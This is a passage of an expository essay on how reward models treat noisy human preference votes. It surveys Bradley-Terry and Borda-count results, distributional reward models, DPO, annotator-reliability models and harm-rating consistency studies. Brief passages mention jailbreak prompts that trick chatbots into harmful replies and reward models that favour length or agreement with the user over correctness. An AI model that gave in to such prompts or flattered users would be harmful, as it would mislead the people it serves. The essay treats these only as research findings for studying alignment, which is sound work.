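One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient. Two sensible people could easily choose differently and stick to their choices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, and that factors such as length, complexity or how someone reads an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements.

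The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset because many pairs have more than one cause. The 14% and 24% for errors are the shares of pairs where an error was at least one of the causes. These errors are mistakes in the chatbot's answers that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others did, not wrong clicks by annotators.

How often annotators split is weak evidence of real disagreement by itself. Four annotators with identical tastes who each independently pick the better answer 90% of the time would fail to be unanimous on 34% of pairs, which is not far from the 39% in MultiPref. The argument therefore depends on the reasons for the splits, which the researchers assigned by reading the pairs. When three of them classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reading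 the answers also can't reveal whether a vote was careless, and since nearly any two answers differ in length or format, a reader can usually find a plausible reason for a careless vote. The study shows convincingly that people have plenty to disagree about, but its evidence is less convincing on how much of the observed disagreement would remain if the same annotators judged the pairs again.

### Whether reward models can tell a split from a consensus

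Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models handle split votes. For each dataset, they trained two versions of a Bradley-Terry model from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one on the majority's choice for each pair and the other on every individual vote. On pairs held back from training, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
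|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators split | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Split, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The MultiPref result is unsurprising with majority labels, because a three-to-one vote and a four-to-zero vote produce the same label. Training on all votes preserves the split, and the formula then implies a small gap on a split pair, as in the example with 55.1%. Yet the MultiPref model was about as confident on split pairs as on agreed ones, and the HelpSteer2 model was only slightly less confident on split pairs. Both models were less confident on ties, so they had learned to recognise answers of similar quality but had barely learned to recognise answers that divide people.

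A second test measured how well a small reward gap predicts a split, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Here, that is the chance that a randomly chosen split pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A language model acting as a judge also had trouble distinguishing split pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, it declared a winner in 74% of split pairs and 73% of agreed pairs. It did somewhat better on HelpSteer2, where the figures were 57% and 65%.

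These results fit the view that single-reward models hide disagreement, but they don't establish what caused the split votes. It would be just as hard for a model to predict which pairs annotators had misjudged.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) formalized this view in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the criterion she was told to apply, or a passing lapse of judgement. In their model, utility depends on both the option and the hidden context. Once the context is fixed, the annotator always picks the option with the higher utility, so all the randomness comes from the context.

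Their main result is that a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average win rate against the others, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. This holds when the data are unlimited, every pair of options comes up equally often, and the model may give each option any score. At the minimum of the loss, each option's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. If the model predicted too few wins for an option, raising its score would lower the loss. Options with higher scores always have higher average predicted win rates, so the scores must rank the options by their average actual win rate.

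An example from the paper's proofs shows that the result can be surprising. In it, 60% of annotators value option A at 10 and the other 40% value it at 0. Option B is worth 3 to 90% of annotators and 1 to the remaining 10%, all of whom value A at 0. Everyone values option C at 2.

| Option | Average value | Votes against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.03 |
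| B | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% | 0 |

A has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each rival. The model still ranks B first, because B beats C so often. Its fitted scores imply that 46% would choose A over B, but A won 60% of those votes. Training a chatbot to maximise this reward would steer it towards B.

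Annotators can also manipulate a Borda count. If slightly more than 10% of all annotators, drawn from those who love A, falsely reported preferring C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 60% and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the ranking does harm. A college admissions chatbot learns from its users, most of whom come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students. It learns to mention the grant less, so most users save a little time, but a few miss out on money for college. Win rates give little weight to how much the minority cares. They add that this can also be a safeguard, since a system that followed whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

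The learned order provably matches the order of average utilities if the hidden context adds independent errors with the same distribution to every option, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. When some options divide people more than others, no method can always recover the averages from comparisons alone. Suppose half the annotators value an option at +3 and half at −1, relative to a rival at 0. The vote is tied, and the option's average is +1. If the values are +1 and −3 instead, the vote is still tied, but the average is −1.

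### Rewards with a spread

Their remedy is to let the model output a distribution of possible rewards for each answer, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version the network gives every answer a mean μ and a variance v, and treats the reward as normally distributed. Then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B))).

The denominator replaces the noise scale, but the network estimates it from the text, separately for each pair. Another version spreads the probability over ten fixed reward levels, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate. More data doesn't necessarily shrink the spread, because the spread reflects variation in the hidden context rather than uncertainty about the estimate.

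The researchers tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts tended to reveal which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. They then measured r², the share of the variation in reward that the model can attribute to the text. For the version with means and variances, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. It fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two, which showed that the model had detected the hidden criterion.

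The spread also helped the researchers rank harmful answers lower. They collected 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of the pairs. The model with ten reward levels preferred it in 32% when they ranked answers by the mean, but in only 13% when they ranked by the 1st percentile of each distribution. With the 1st percentile, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

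The experiment shows that a spread can reveal a conflict that researchers put into the data, but natural disagreement is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues trained this kind of model on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and got AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57 for identifying split pairs. Their own version, which also learned from ties and from the strength of preferences, reached 0.62 and 0.58, and a model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point scores reached 0.65. All of these results are only slightly better than guessing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extends the version with means and variances and tests it on four datasets with several votes per pair.

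### One chatbot for several types of user

Shirali and colleagues argue that if a single chatbot must serve people with different rewards, its developer should aim for the average reward across types of user, weighted by how common each type is. DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on comparisons, does not reach this target. They show that it too ranks answers by the Borda count, so the ranking depends on which answers happened to be in the comparisons.

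| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for half the users | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the other half | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average reward. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two share the rest equally, DPO also ranks answer 2 first. At 4%, DPO ranks answer 1 first, even with unlimited data. When all three answers are equally common and each annotator has a noise scale of 1, DPO ranks answer 1 above answer 2, but doubling the noise scale reverses that order. Inconsistency within each annotator can therefore change how DPO ranks answers that people disagree about, although it doesn't affect the average reward.

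To see how often sampling matters in practice, they estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Varying the sampling could change the Borda ranking of the response options in 306 questions, and the top option in 136. The ranking stayed the same in 80% of the questions, however they varied the sampling.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that anonymous votes cannot reveal the ranking by average reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who suggest asking annotators for more than a choice between two answers. Shirali and colleagues instead propose recording some information about the annotators. Knowing which pairs of votes came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

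With one vote from every type of user on each pair, an exact method can recover the average gap. For the annotators with gaps of +4 and −2, it takes one annotator from each half and keeps only the cases in which they agree. The odds that they agree on A rather than on B are e⁴ × e⁻² = e², or about 7.4 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is 2, and dividing it by the number of types, two, gives the true average gap of 1. These two annotators agree only 13% of the time, and the method discards the other votes. The paper proves that with more than three types, no training loss of this direct kind can use the discarded votes and still find the right answer.

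One simulation had three types of user, who preferred short, medium-length and long texts. A reward model that ignored their disagreement and trained on pooled votes correctly ordered 89.6% of test pairs by true average reward. Training on unanimous votes raised this to 93.9%.

### Disagreement that a clearer question would remove

Some of the splits may come from different ideas of what the user wanted rather than differences in taste. One HelpSteer2 prompt says only "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a database program. One chatbot introduced itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Two annotators could disagree about which reply the user wanted, and a sentence of explanation might lead them to agree. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) finds that common test sets contain many such prompts and warns that they can make judgements arbitrary. It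 proposes showing evaluators follow-up questions and answers that clarify what the user meant. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), annotators who rated a dialogue system's replies agreed more when they saw more of the preceding conversation.

Defenders of the disagreement reading can reply that unclear prompts contribute to only 20–22% of the diverging pairs, far fewer than length does. This figure may be too low, because whether a long answer is better often depends on who is asking. An annotator who knew that a physics student had asked the question might stop objecting to the detail.

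Their better reply is that real users send unclear prompts too. A reward model, like the annotators, has to score answers to these prompts without a record of what the user meant, and the annotators' different readings may correspond to what different users mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore count differences in interpretation as hidden context. Ambiguity calls for a different practical response than taste does, however, because a chatbot can ask the user what she meant.

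Making the question more precise can also lead annotators to agree on misleading labels. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who defined violence on television so strictly that their annotators agreed very well, but the labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll would treat disagreement as noise when annotators count the words in a document, and as signal when they must draw on their own beliefs, for instance to identify sexist language. Image labelling falls in between because a picture can be ambiguous.

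### Errors inside the spread

A learned spread may also contain error. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that hidden context includes irrational and noisy decisions, and Thurstone's wavering judge is a special case of their model. A wide spread therefore shows that something outside the text affected the votes, but not what. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, both answers name the wrong algorithm for a number theory problem. Annotators who can't check the mathematics may split over them, and a distributional model could learn a wide spread for both answers even though everybody wanted the correct algorithm.

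Removing a few bad annotators would probably not eliminate the noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harm, and compared this with random answers. Most annotators' ratings varied less than random answers would, but consistency differed by degrees across annotators, with no separate cluster of unreliable people.

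Kraus and Kroll accept that subjective tasks also contain noise, and recommend reducing it first with pilot studies, training and short sessions. Siththaranjan and colleagues advise developers to read the answers with the widest spreads before deciding what to do about them. They can also point out that their criticism of single-score training applies wherever the spread comes from. Mistakes concentrated on hard-to-check answers violate the equal-errors condition just as divided tastes do, and either may lead the model to rank the options wrongly. But if the spread is mostly error, averaging the annotators' apparent rewards would be the wrong remedy, because it would give weight to their mistakes.

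## The case that the noise is annotation error

If the noise is annotation error, an annotator has an answer she would endorse after careful thought and with the relevant facts, but she sometimes votes for a different one, perhaps because she is rushed, tired, not informed enough to judge, or confused by the screen. The noise term then describes how often votes differ from the answers annotators would endorse, and the reward model has to recover those answers.

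The view that the noise is annotation error is most convincing when a question has a correct answer. Annotators who vote for the wrong way to remove a bicycle pedal have made a mistake, not expressed a preference. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, supports the view with evidence from training, where reward models often put more weight on an answer's length or its agreement with the user than on its correctness. It attributes this to unreliable votes from annotators who lack knowledge or time, or who have cognitive biases. Most people who vote for a long false answer would presumably change their vote if they learned it was false.

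Errors may also become more common. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) point out that language models become harder for people to supervise as the models take on harder tasks. They simulated unreliable comparisons with small language models and with people working under a time limit.

### A fixed chance of a random answer

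In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds on average to say which was better. They could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare.

To the Bradley-Terry formula the researchers added a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. They reasoned that people make errors at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero even when one clip is far better. A random answer is right half the time, so this is the same as flipping 5% of the labels. With e as the flip rate, and the noise scale set to 1,

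P(A over B) = (1 − e) · σ(gap) + e · (1 − σ(gap)).

Experimental economists' trembles work the same way, but without the logistic noise. The table shows how often the worse option wins under this formula and under a model with no flips but twice the noise scale.

| Reward gap | s = 1, no flips | s = 1, 5% flips | s = 2, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.3% | 18.2% |
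| 6 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| 12 | under 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.2% |

With label flips, the error rate never falls below 5%, however large the score gap between the two items. A larger noise scale adds many more errors when the gap is small, but the rate of these errors still falls toward zero as the gap grows.

The floor reduces how much the network learns from a vote that contradicts a confident prediction. Suppose the network scores A above B by 6 and an annotator chooses B. The ordinary loss for that vote is 6.0, and narrowing the gap slightly lowers the loss by almost the same amount. With the floor, the loss is 2.95, and narrowing the gap by the same amount lowers it only about 4% as much. The floor in effect treats the vote as a probable annotation error.

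The correction therefore widens the gaps that the model fits to lopsided votes. For the goldfish poems, which split 70 to 30, the gap grows only from 0.85 to 0.96, but for a 90 to 10 split it grows from 2.2 to 2.8. At 95 to 5, the ordinary model fits a gap of 2.9, but the corrected model has no finite best fit, because flips alone explain all five votes for B. If those five annotators firmly prefer B and would vote the same way again, the corrected model wrongly attributes their votes to error.

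Christiano and colleagues give little evidence for the 10%. They report that their modifications to the basic method helped in early experiments, but when they removed components to see what each contributed, they did not remove the error term. Removing it would have told them little, because those tests used artificial labels that followed the true reward exactly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues do not say how they chose the figure, and in an appendix it estimates the share of random answers from the data instead.

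Their other results are consistent with some human error. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as artificial ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer artificial labels. The researchers list labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of work as possible causes. In Qbert, the player trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. More careful contractors might not have helped there, since the clips may have shown too little.

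Later researchers who simulate annotators often distinguish several kinds of error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reward learning, starts with an annotator who always picks the option with the higher reward. It then lowers her rationality coefficient to make close calls noisy, flips a fixed share of her answers, or makes her short-sighted, so that she judges a clip mainly by its ending. The short-sighted annotator's errors all favor clips with better endings, and neither a flip rate nor a noise scale can represent that bias.

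### A coefficient for each annotator

A single error rate treats careful and careless annotators alike. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead give every annotator j a rationality coefficient c(j) between −1 and 1:

P(j chooses A over B) = σ(c(j) · (r(A) − r(B))).

An annotator with a coefficient of 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with a coefficient of 0 picks at random, and one with −1 is an "adversary" who tends to pick the worse option. Choices do not identify the scale here either, so the researchers fix the spread of the rewards by convention.

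Their algorithm alternates between estimating the annotators' coefficients and estimating the rewards. It sets each annotator's coefficient according to how consistently her choices agree with the current rewards, then recalculates the rewards, weighting each vote by the annotator's coefficient. It ignores votes from annotators with a coefficient of zero and counts votes from those with a negative coefficient in favour of the option they rejected.

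Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, instead gives each annotator their own flip rate. The two models differ on obvious cases. An annotator with a small positive coefficient still makes almost no errors when the gap is large enough, whereas a Crowd-BT annotator with a flip rate of 20% gets one in five comparisons wrong, however obvious the answer.

Shejole and colleagues compared both models with ordinary Bradley-Terry on two datasets that had an external standard of truth. In one, 4,091 people said which of two faces looked older, and in the other, 624 people said which of two passages was harder to read.

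| Model | Faces: pairs ordered correctly | Passages: pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT (own flip rate) | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Own rationality coefficient | 79.2% | 69.6% |

The gains are small, and negligible on the faces, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed on pairs with a large age difference. The figures are also no reason to prefer one account of error over the other. Modelling each annotator separately helped much more when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the annotators. Ordinary Bradley-Terry then performed much worse, while the model with individual coefficients still performed well.

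A person's age is a fact, so someone who keeps picking the younger face is making mistakes. Often no such fact determines which chatbot answer is better. If the reward gap is again +4 for annotators who like detail and −2 for those who like brevity, a coefficient of −0.5 fits the second group perfectly, because −0.5 × 4 is −2. The model would then class people who like short answers as adversaries and count their votes as further evidence for long ones. It would fit equally well with brevity as the true reward and the people who like detail as adversaries, since reversing the sign of every reward and every coefficient changes no probability. An annotator's coefficient measures reliability only if most annotators share the same standard.

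### What an annotator is able to judge

Giving each annotator a single coefficient also treats her as equally reliable on every pair. A cyclist may be a good judge of the pedal answers and a poor judge of answers about tax law. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's vote is likely to match her true preferences, given her knowledge and judgement. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. The paper presents this adjustment as a complement to other remedies, such as asking only easy questions, giving annotators an AI assistant, or relying mainly on feedback from AI models.

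The pedal example shows why such an adjustment has to do more than add noise. Suppose annotators would, on reflection, give the correct answer A an advantage of 3 for accuracy and the friendlier answer B an advantage of 1 for tone. The true gap is +2, and informed annotators would choose A 88% of the time. If these annotators notice only a fifth of the difference in accuracy, the gap they perceive is 0.2 × 3 − 1, or −0.4, and only 40% choose A. Training on more votes would make the reward model rank B above A more reliably. A larger noise scale or a flip rate below one half can't correct this, because both move the vote split towards 50% without changing which answer has the majority. A model given the figure of one fifth could recover the advantage of 3 by applying it to accuracy alone.

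However, the votes alone can't determine that figure, because annotators who care about accuracy one-fifth as much but notice every factual error would vote in exactly the same way. Someone has to find out separately what the annotators can judge, for instance by testing them on questions with known answers. A developer who instead assumes that they miss most factual errors will train a model that values accuracy highly, whether or not the annotators do.

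### When there is no preference to get wrong

All these models rest on the assumption that there is a right answer for the vote to miss. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that there always is one. They place annotators' responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about what a person values, to genuine preferences. The idea of a non-attitude comes from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that looked random. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

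Their evidence comes from ratings, not pairwise comparisons. In the PRISM dataset, people scored chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt, from the same chatbot, at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They then sorted these cases by their probable causes.

| Type | What lies behind the ratings | Example of one person's ratings | Cases |
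|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made up on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or confusion about the task | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that has not become firm | Agreement with a statement condemning people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 |

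Only the four measurement artifacts are errors in the ordinary sense, where the label differs from the answer the person would have given with more care. Under this classification, most of the inconsistency supports the error reading no more than the disagreement reading, because someone who rates a greeting 10 and then 100 has no considered view that a better model could recover.

The proportions are uncertain, though. The researchers assigned the categories by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they predictably classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so the figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. A rating also depends on how a person uses the scale. An annotator might give a greeting 50 because it is nothing special and later 100 because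 nothing is wrong with it, yet choose it over a rude reply both times.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a random utility model suits some constructed preferences. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defensibly train on it. They object that the model does not distinguish her from someone who has no preference, or whose votes depend on the wording or the order of the options.

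### How common the inconsistency is

For a broader count, the researchers compared each person's ratings of similar prompts and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The PRISM figure probably overstates how inconsistent people were, because the prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs but the chatbots' answers were identical in only 65, and people may well score different answers differently.

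PluriHarms had nobody rate the same prompt twice, so it relied on seven pairs of similar prompts. It counts three of these pairs as the same request in different words, and on those three, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating was also 15 points higher for the first version, so annotators in general may have seen a difference. A pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of annotation error, because the average ratings were 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart.

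### What filtering does to harm ratings

To measure consistency across the whole of PluriHarms, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and computed for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance in random sets of her ratings.

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgements rather than being symmetric noise. They also report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

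The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, although the paper's abstract describes them as the shift that filtering produces. If the two halves contribute equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about half as much, 6.6 points.

The flipped verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%. It also does not compare these results with those from a randomly chosen half, which would probably flip some of the prompts with ratings close to 50.

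More basically, the ratio can make people look inconsistent because they draw distinctions. Suppose two annotators rate ten prompts, five about weapons and five harmless ones about money. The strict annotator gives every weapons prompt 100. The lenient one gives 100 to two requests for bomb-making instructions and 0 to three questions about museum pieces. Both give the money prompts 0. The strict annotator's ratio for weapons is 0, while the lenient one's is about 1.7, which is supposedly worse than random, although she may have thought harder. Her average rating across all ten prompts is 20, against 50 for the strict annotator. Careful people can therefore produce the same link between inconsistency and leniency that error would, and PluriHarms has no repeated prompts to separate the two explanations. Showing the same annotator identical pairs twice would avoid the problem.

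In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variance in the ratio, lasting differences between annotators account for about a tenth, and demographic and psychological traits predict almost nothing. This is evidence against a fixed coefficient for each annotator, at least for judgements of harm. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

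### A steady misreading passes every retest

Ghafouri and colleagues stress that consistency checks don't detect when annotators judge something other than what the developer meant to ask about. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Suppose a student writes that she has failed an exam, and one chatbot consoles her while the other draws up a study plan. An annotator who understands "helpful" as supportive will choose the consoling answer today and again next month, so these votes will pass a consistency check even if the developer meant something else by the word.

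Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. They look for it by asking people how they understood a question, or by checking whether groups that give similar answers to related questions give different answers to that one.

Such a vote is an error if the annotator would change it given a clearer instruction. If she would switch to the study plan on learning that the developer meant practical help, her original label was a mistake and the developer should rewrite the question. If she still insists that a student in distress needs comfort first, she disagrees about what a chatbot should do. Siththaranjan and colleagues' term "hidden context" covers both cases, so a developer who responds to it by personalising the chatbot may be tailoring it to a misunderstanding.

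### Who a filter removes

Developers who hold the error view want to discard bad annotators, but a filter based on consistency can easily discard the wrong ones. Suppose two annotators are equally careful and both have a noise scale of 1. The first gets pairs with a reward gap of 3, and the second gets pairs with a gap of 0.5. On a retest, the first gives the same answer 91% of the time and the second only 53%. A filter that requires 80% consistency removes the second annotator because she had the harder cases, which are the ones where a developer most needs votes.

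Filters that measure agreement with the majority carry a different risk, because they penalise annotators who hold a minority view, even consistently. Kraus and Kroll's distinction between counting words and judging sexist language applies here, since the majority's answer is good evidence of the correct one only when a correct answer exists.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to discard careless labels without discarding minorities. They built on MACE, an earlier statistical model that estimates one true label for each item along with how often each annotator is careless. NUTMEG allows a different true label for each group of annotators, for example each age group. An annotator is attentive with probability a, which she keeps for all items, and then gives her group's label. Otherwise she follows a habit, such as always clicking the first option:

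The probability that an annotator gives label L is a · (1 if L is her group's label, otherwise 0) + (1 − a) · (her habitual rate of L).

If most younger annotators call a message polite and most older ones call it rude, MACE would lower its estimate of the smaller group's reliability. NUTMEG can assign the message two labels and lower its reliability estimate only for annotators who often disagree with their own group.

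The researchers first tested this on artificial data with 150 annotators, about a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. NUTMEG's estimates of how attentive the annotators were had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed on more items, MACE recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. The test favoured NUTMEG, however, because the simulated annotators behaved exactly as it assumes.

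Small groups remain a problem even then. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its views. When it made up 10%, even 15 were too few. When the groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG also overestimated how often they did.

Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people whose gender, age, race and education were known, and trained language models to predict how each group's ratings would be distributed. For politeness, labels cleaned with NUTMEG gave better predictions than majority votes, MACE or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. The researchers concluded that the groups did not differ systematically in their offensiveness ratings, although the examples were highly subjective. People may disagree, for example, about whether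 a swear word makes an encouraging message offensive. If people within every demographic group disagree in this way, NUTMEG has to treat one side as careless.

The researchers acknowledge that real groups contain more variation than their model allows. They suggest grouping annotators by behaviour when demographic information is missing or unhelpful, but they did not test this. They tested NUTMEG only on category labels, and its assumption that each group has one true label would be a strong one for pairwise comparisons. Suppose the 100 readers of the goldfish poems belong to two groups of 50, and poem A gets 45 votes in the first group and 25 in the second. NUTMEG can plausibly treat the five dissenting votes in the first group as careless errors. In the second group it must label one poem the true favourite and treat the 25 votes for the other as errors, whereas a Bradley-Terry model fitted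 to that group would give the two poems the same score.

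## The case that the noise is only a modelling convenience

The disagreement and error readings both treat the noise term as a fact about annotators. Some researchers don't need it to be one, because their aim is to have a computer learn scores from votes. The logistic curve gives them a smooth loss, meaning that a small change in two scores changes the loss a little, so training can improve the scores in small steps. For the goldfish poems, the curve only has to turn 70 votes against 30 into a usable gap between the poems' scores, and it need not describe how any of the 100 readers chose.

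*From Approximation to Emergence* advises reading the Bradley-Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents its method, DPO, as training with "a simple cross-entropy loss", meaning the logistic loss used here. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) go further in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, arguing that a reward model does not have to predict choice probabilities accurately, as long as it ranks a chatbot's answers reliably.

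### One vote per pair

The practical argument for this view starts from how few votes each answer gets. Sun and colleagues compare reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two chatbots. In the data they cite, 130 chatbots took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. That is enough to measure a chatbot's win rate as, say, 70%. In a reward model's training data, an answer typically gets one vote, in one comparison. Its observed share is therefore 0% or 100%, which is a poor estimate of how often people would choose it.

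No finite gap minimises the loss when there is a single vote for A, just as when a vote is unanimous. Suppose training changes only this gap, d, which starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the steepness of the loss, 1/(1 + e^d). After t units of training, d + e^d = 1 + t.

| Units of training | Reward gap | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% |
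| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |

All three rows come from the same annotator and the same vote. Whether the model predicts 90% or 99.9% depends on when the developer stopped training. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, would also limit the gap, by an amount the developer controls.

Rare comparisons can make the ranking wrong, as well as the scale. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which option 1 has a true reward of 1 and options 2 and 3 have a reward of 0. The data compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. With probability 27%, the single vote goes to option 3, and the best fit then puts option 3 infinitely far above option 1. A system trained to maximise these scores would always pick option 3, even though its true reward is 0. The paper proposes repeatedly replacing the recorded votes with softer labels that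 the model helps to produce. The softness in those labels comes from the model, so it doesn't measure annotators either.

Trained reward models seem to have score gaps that are too large. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained a simple reward model on each of four public datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each, and tested all four models on the same pairs. The models' average gaps ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. If gaps are roughly normally distributed around zero with an average size of 11.3, a model whose probabilities are right should order about 96% of pairs correctly. The model with that average gap ordered 82% correctly, and the other three between 74% and 78%. Some of the shortfall may arise because the test labels came from another reward model and may differ from those the original annotators would have given.

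The argument from single votes exaggerates how freely the gaps can grow. A network also learns from similar pairs, and conflicting votes on those pairs limit how large a gap grows. Zhu and colleagues cite the finding that a reward model's loss on new comparisons can start to rise after one epoch, which is one pass through the training data. During that first pass every vote is new to the network, so it can't have memorised any. If a developer stops training after that pass, the gaps partly reflect how often votes contradict the network's predictions.

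### Preferences that look certain

Widening gaps do more damage in DPO, which has no separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the logistic curve. They write down a general aim for training a chatbot:

maximise the average of Ψ(p) − β × distance from the starting model.

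Here p is the probability that people prefer the chatbot's answer to a comparison answer, Ψ is any non-decreasing function, β is the KL coefficient, and the distance is the KL divergence. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both have this objective with Ψ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log odds.

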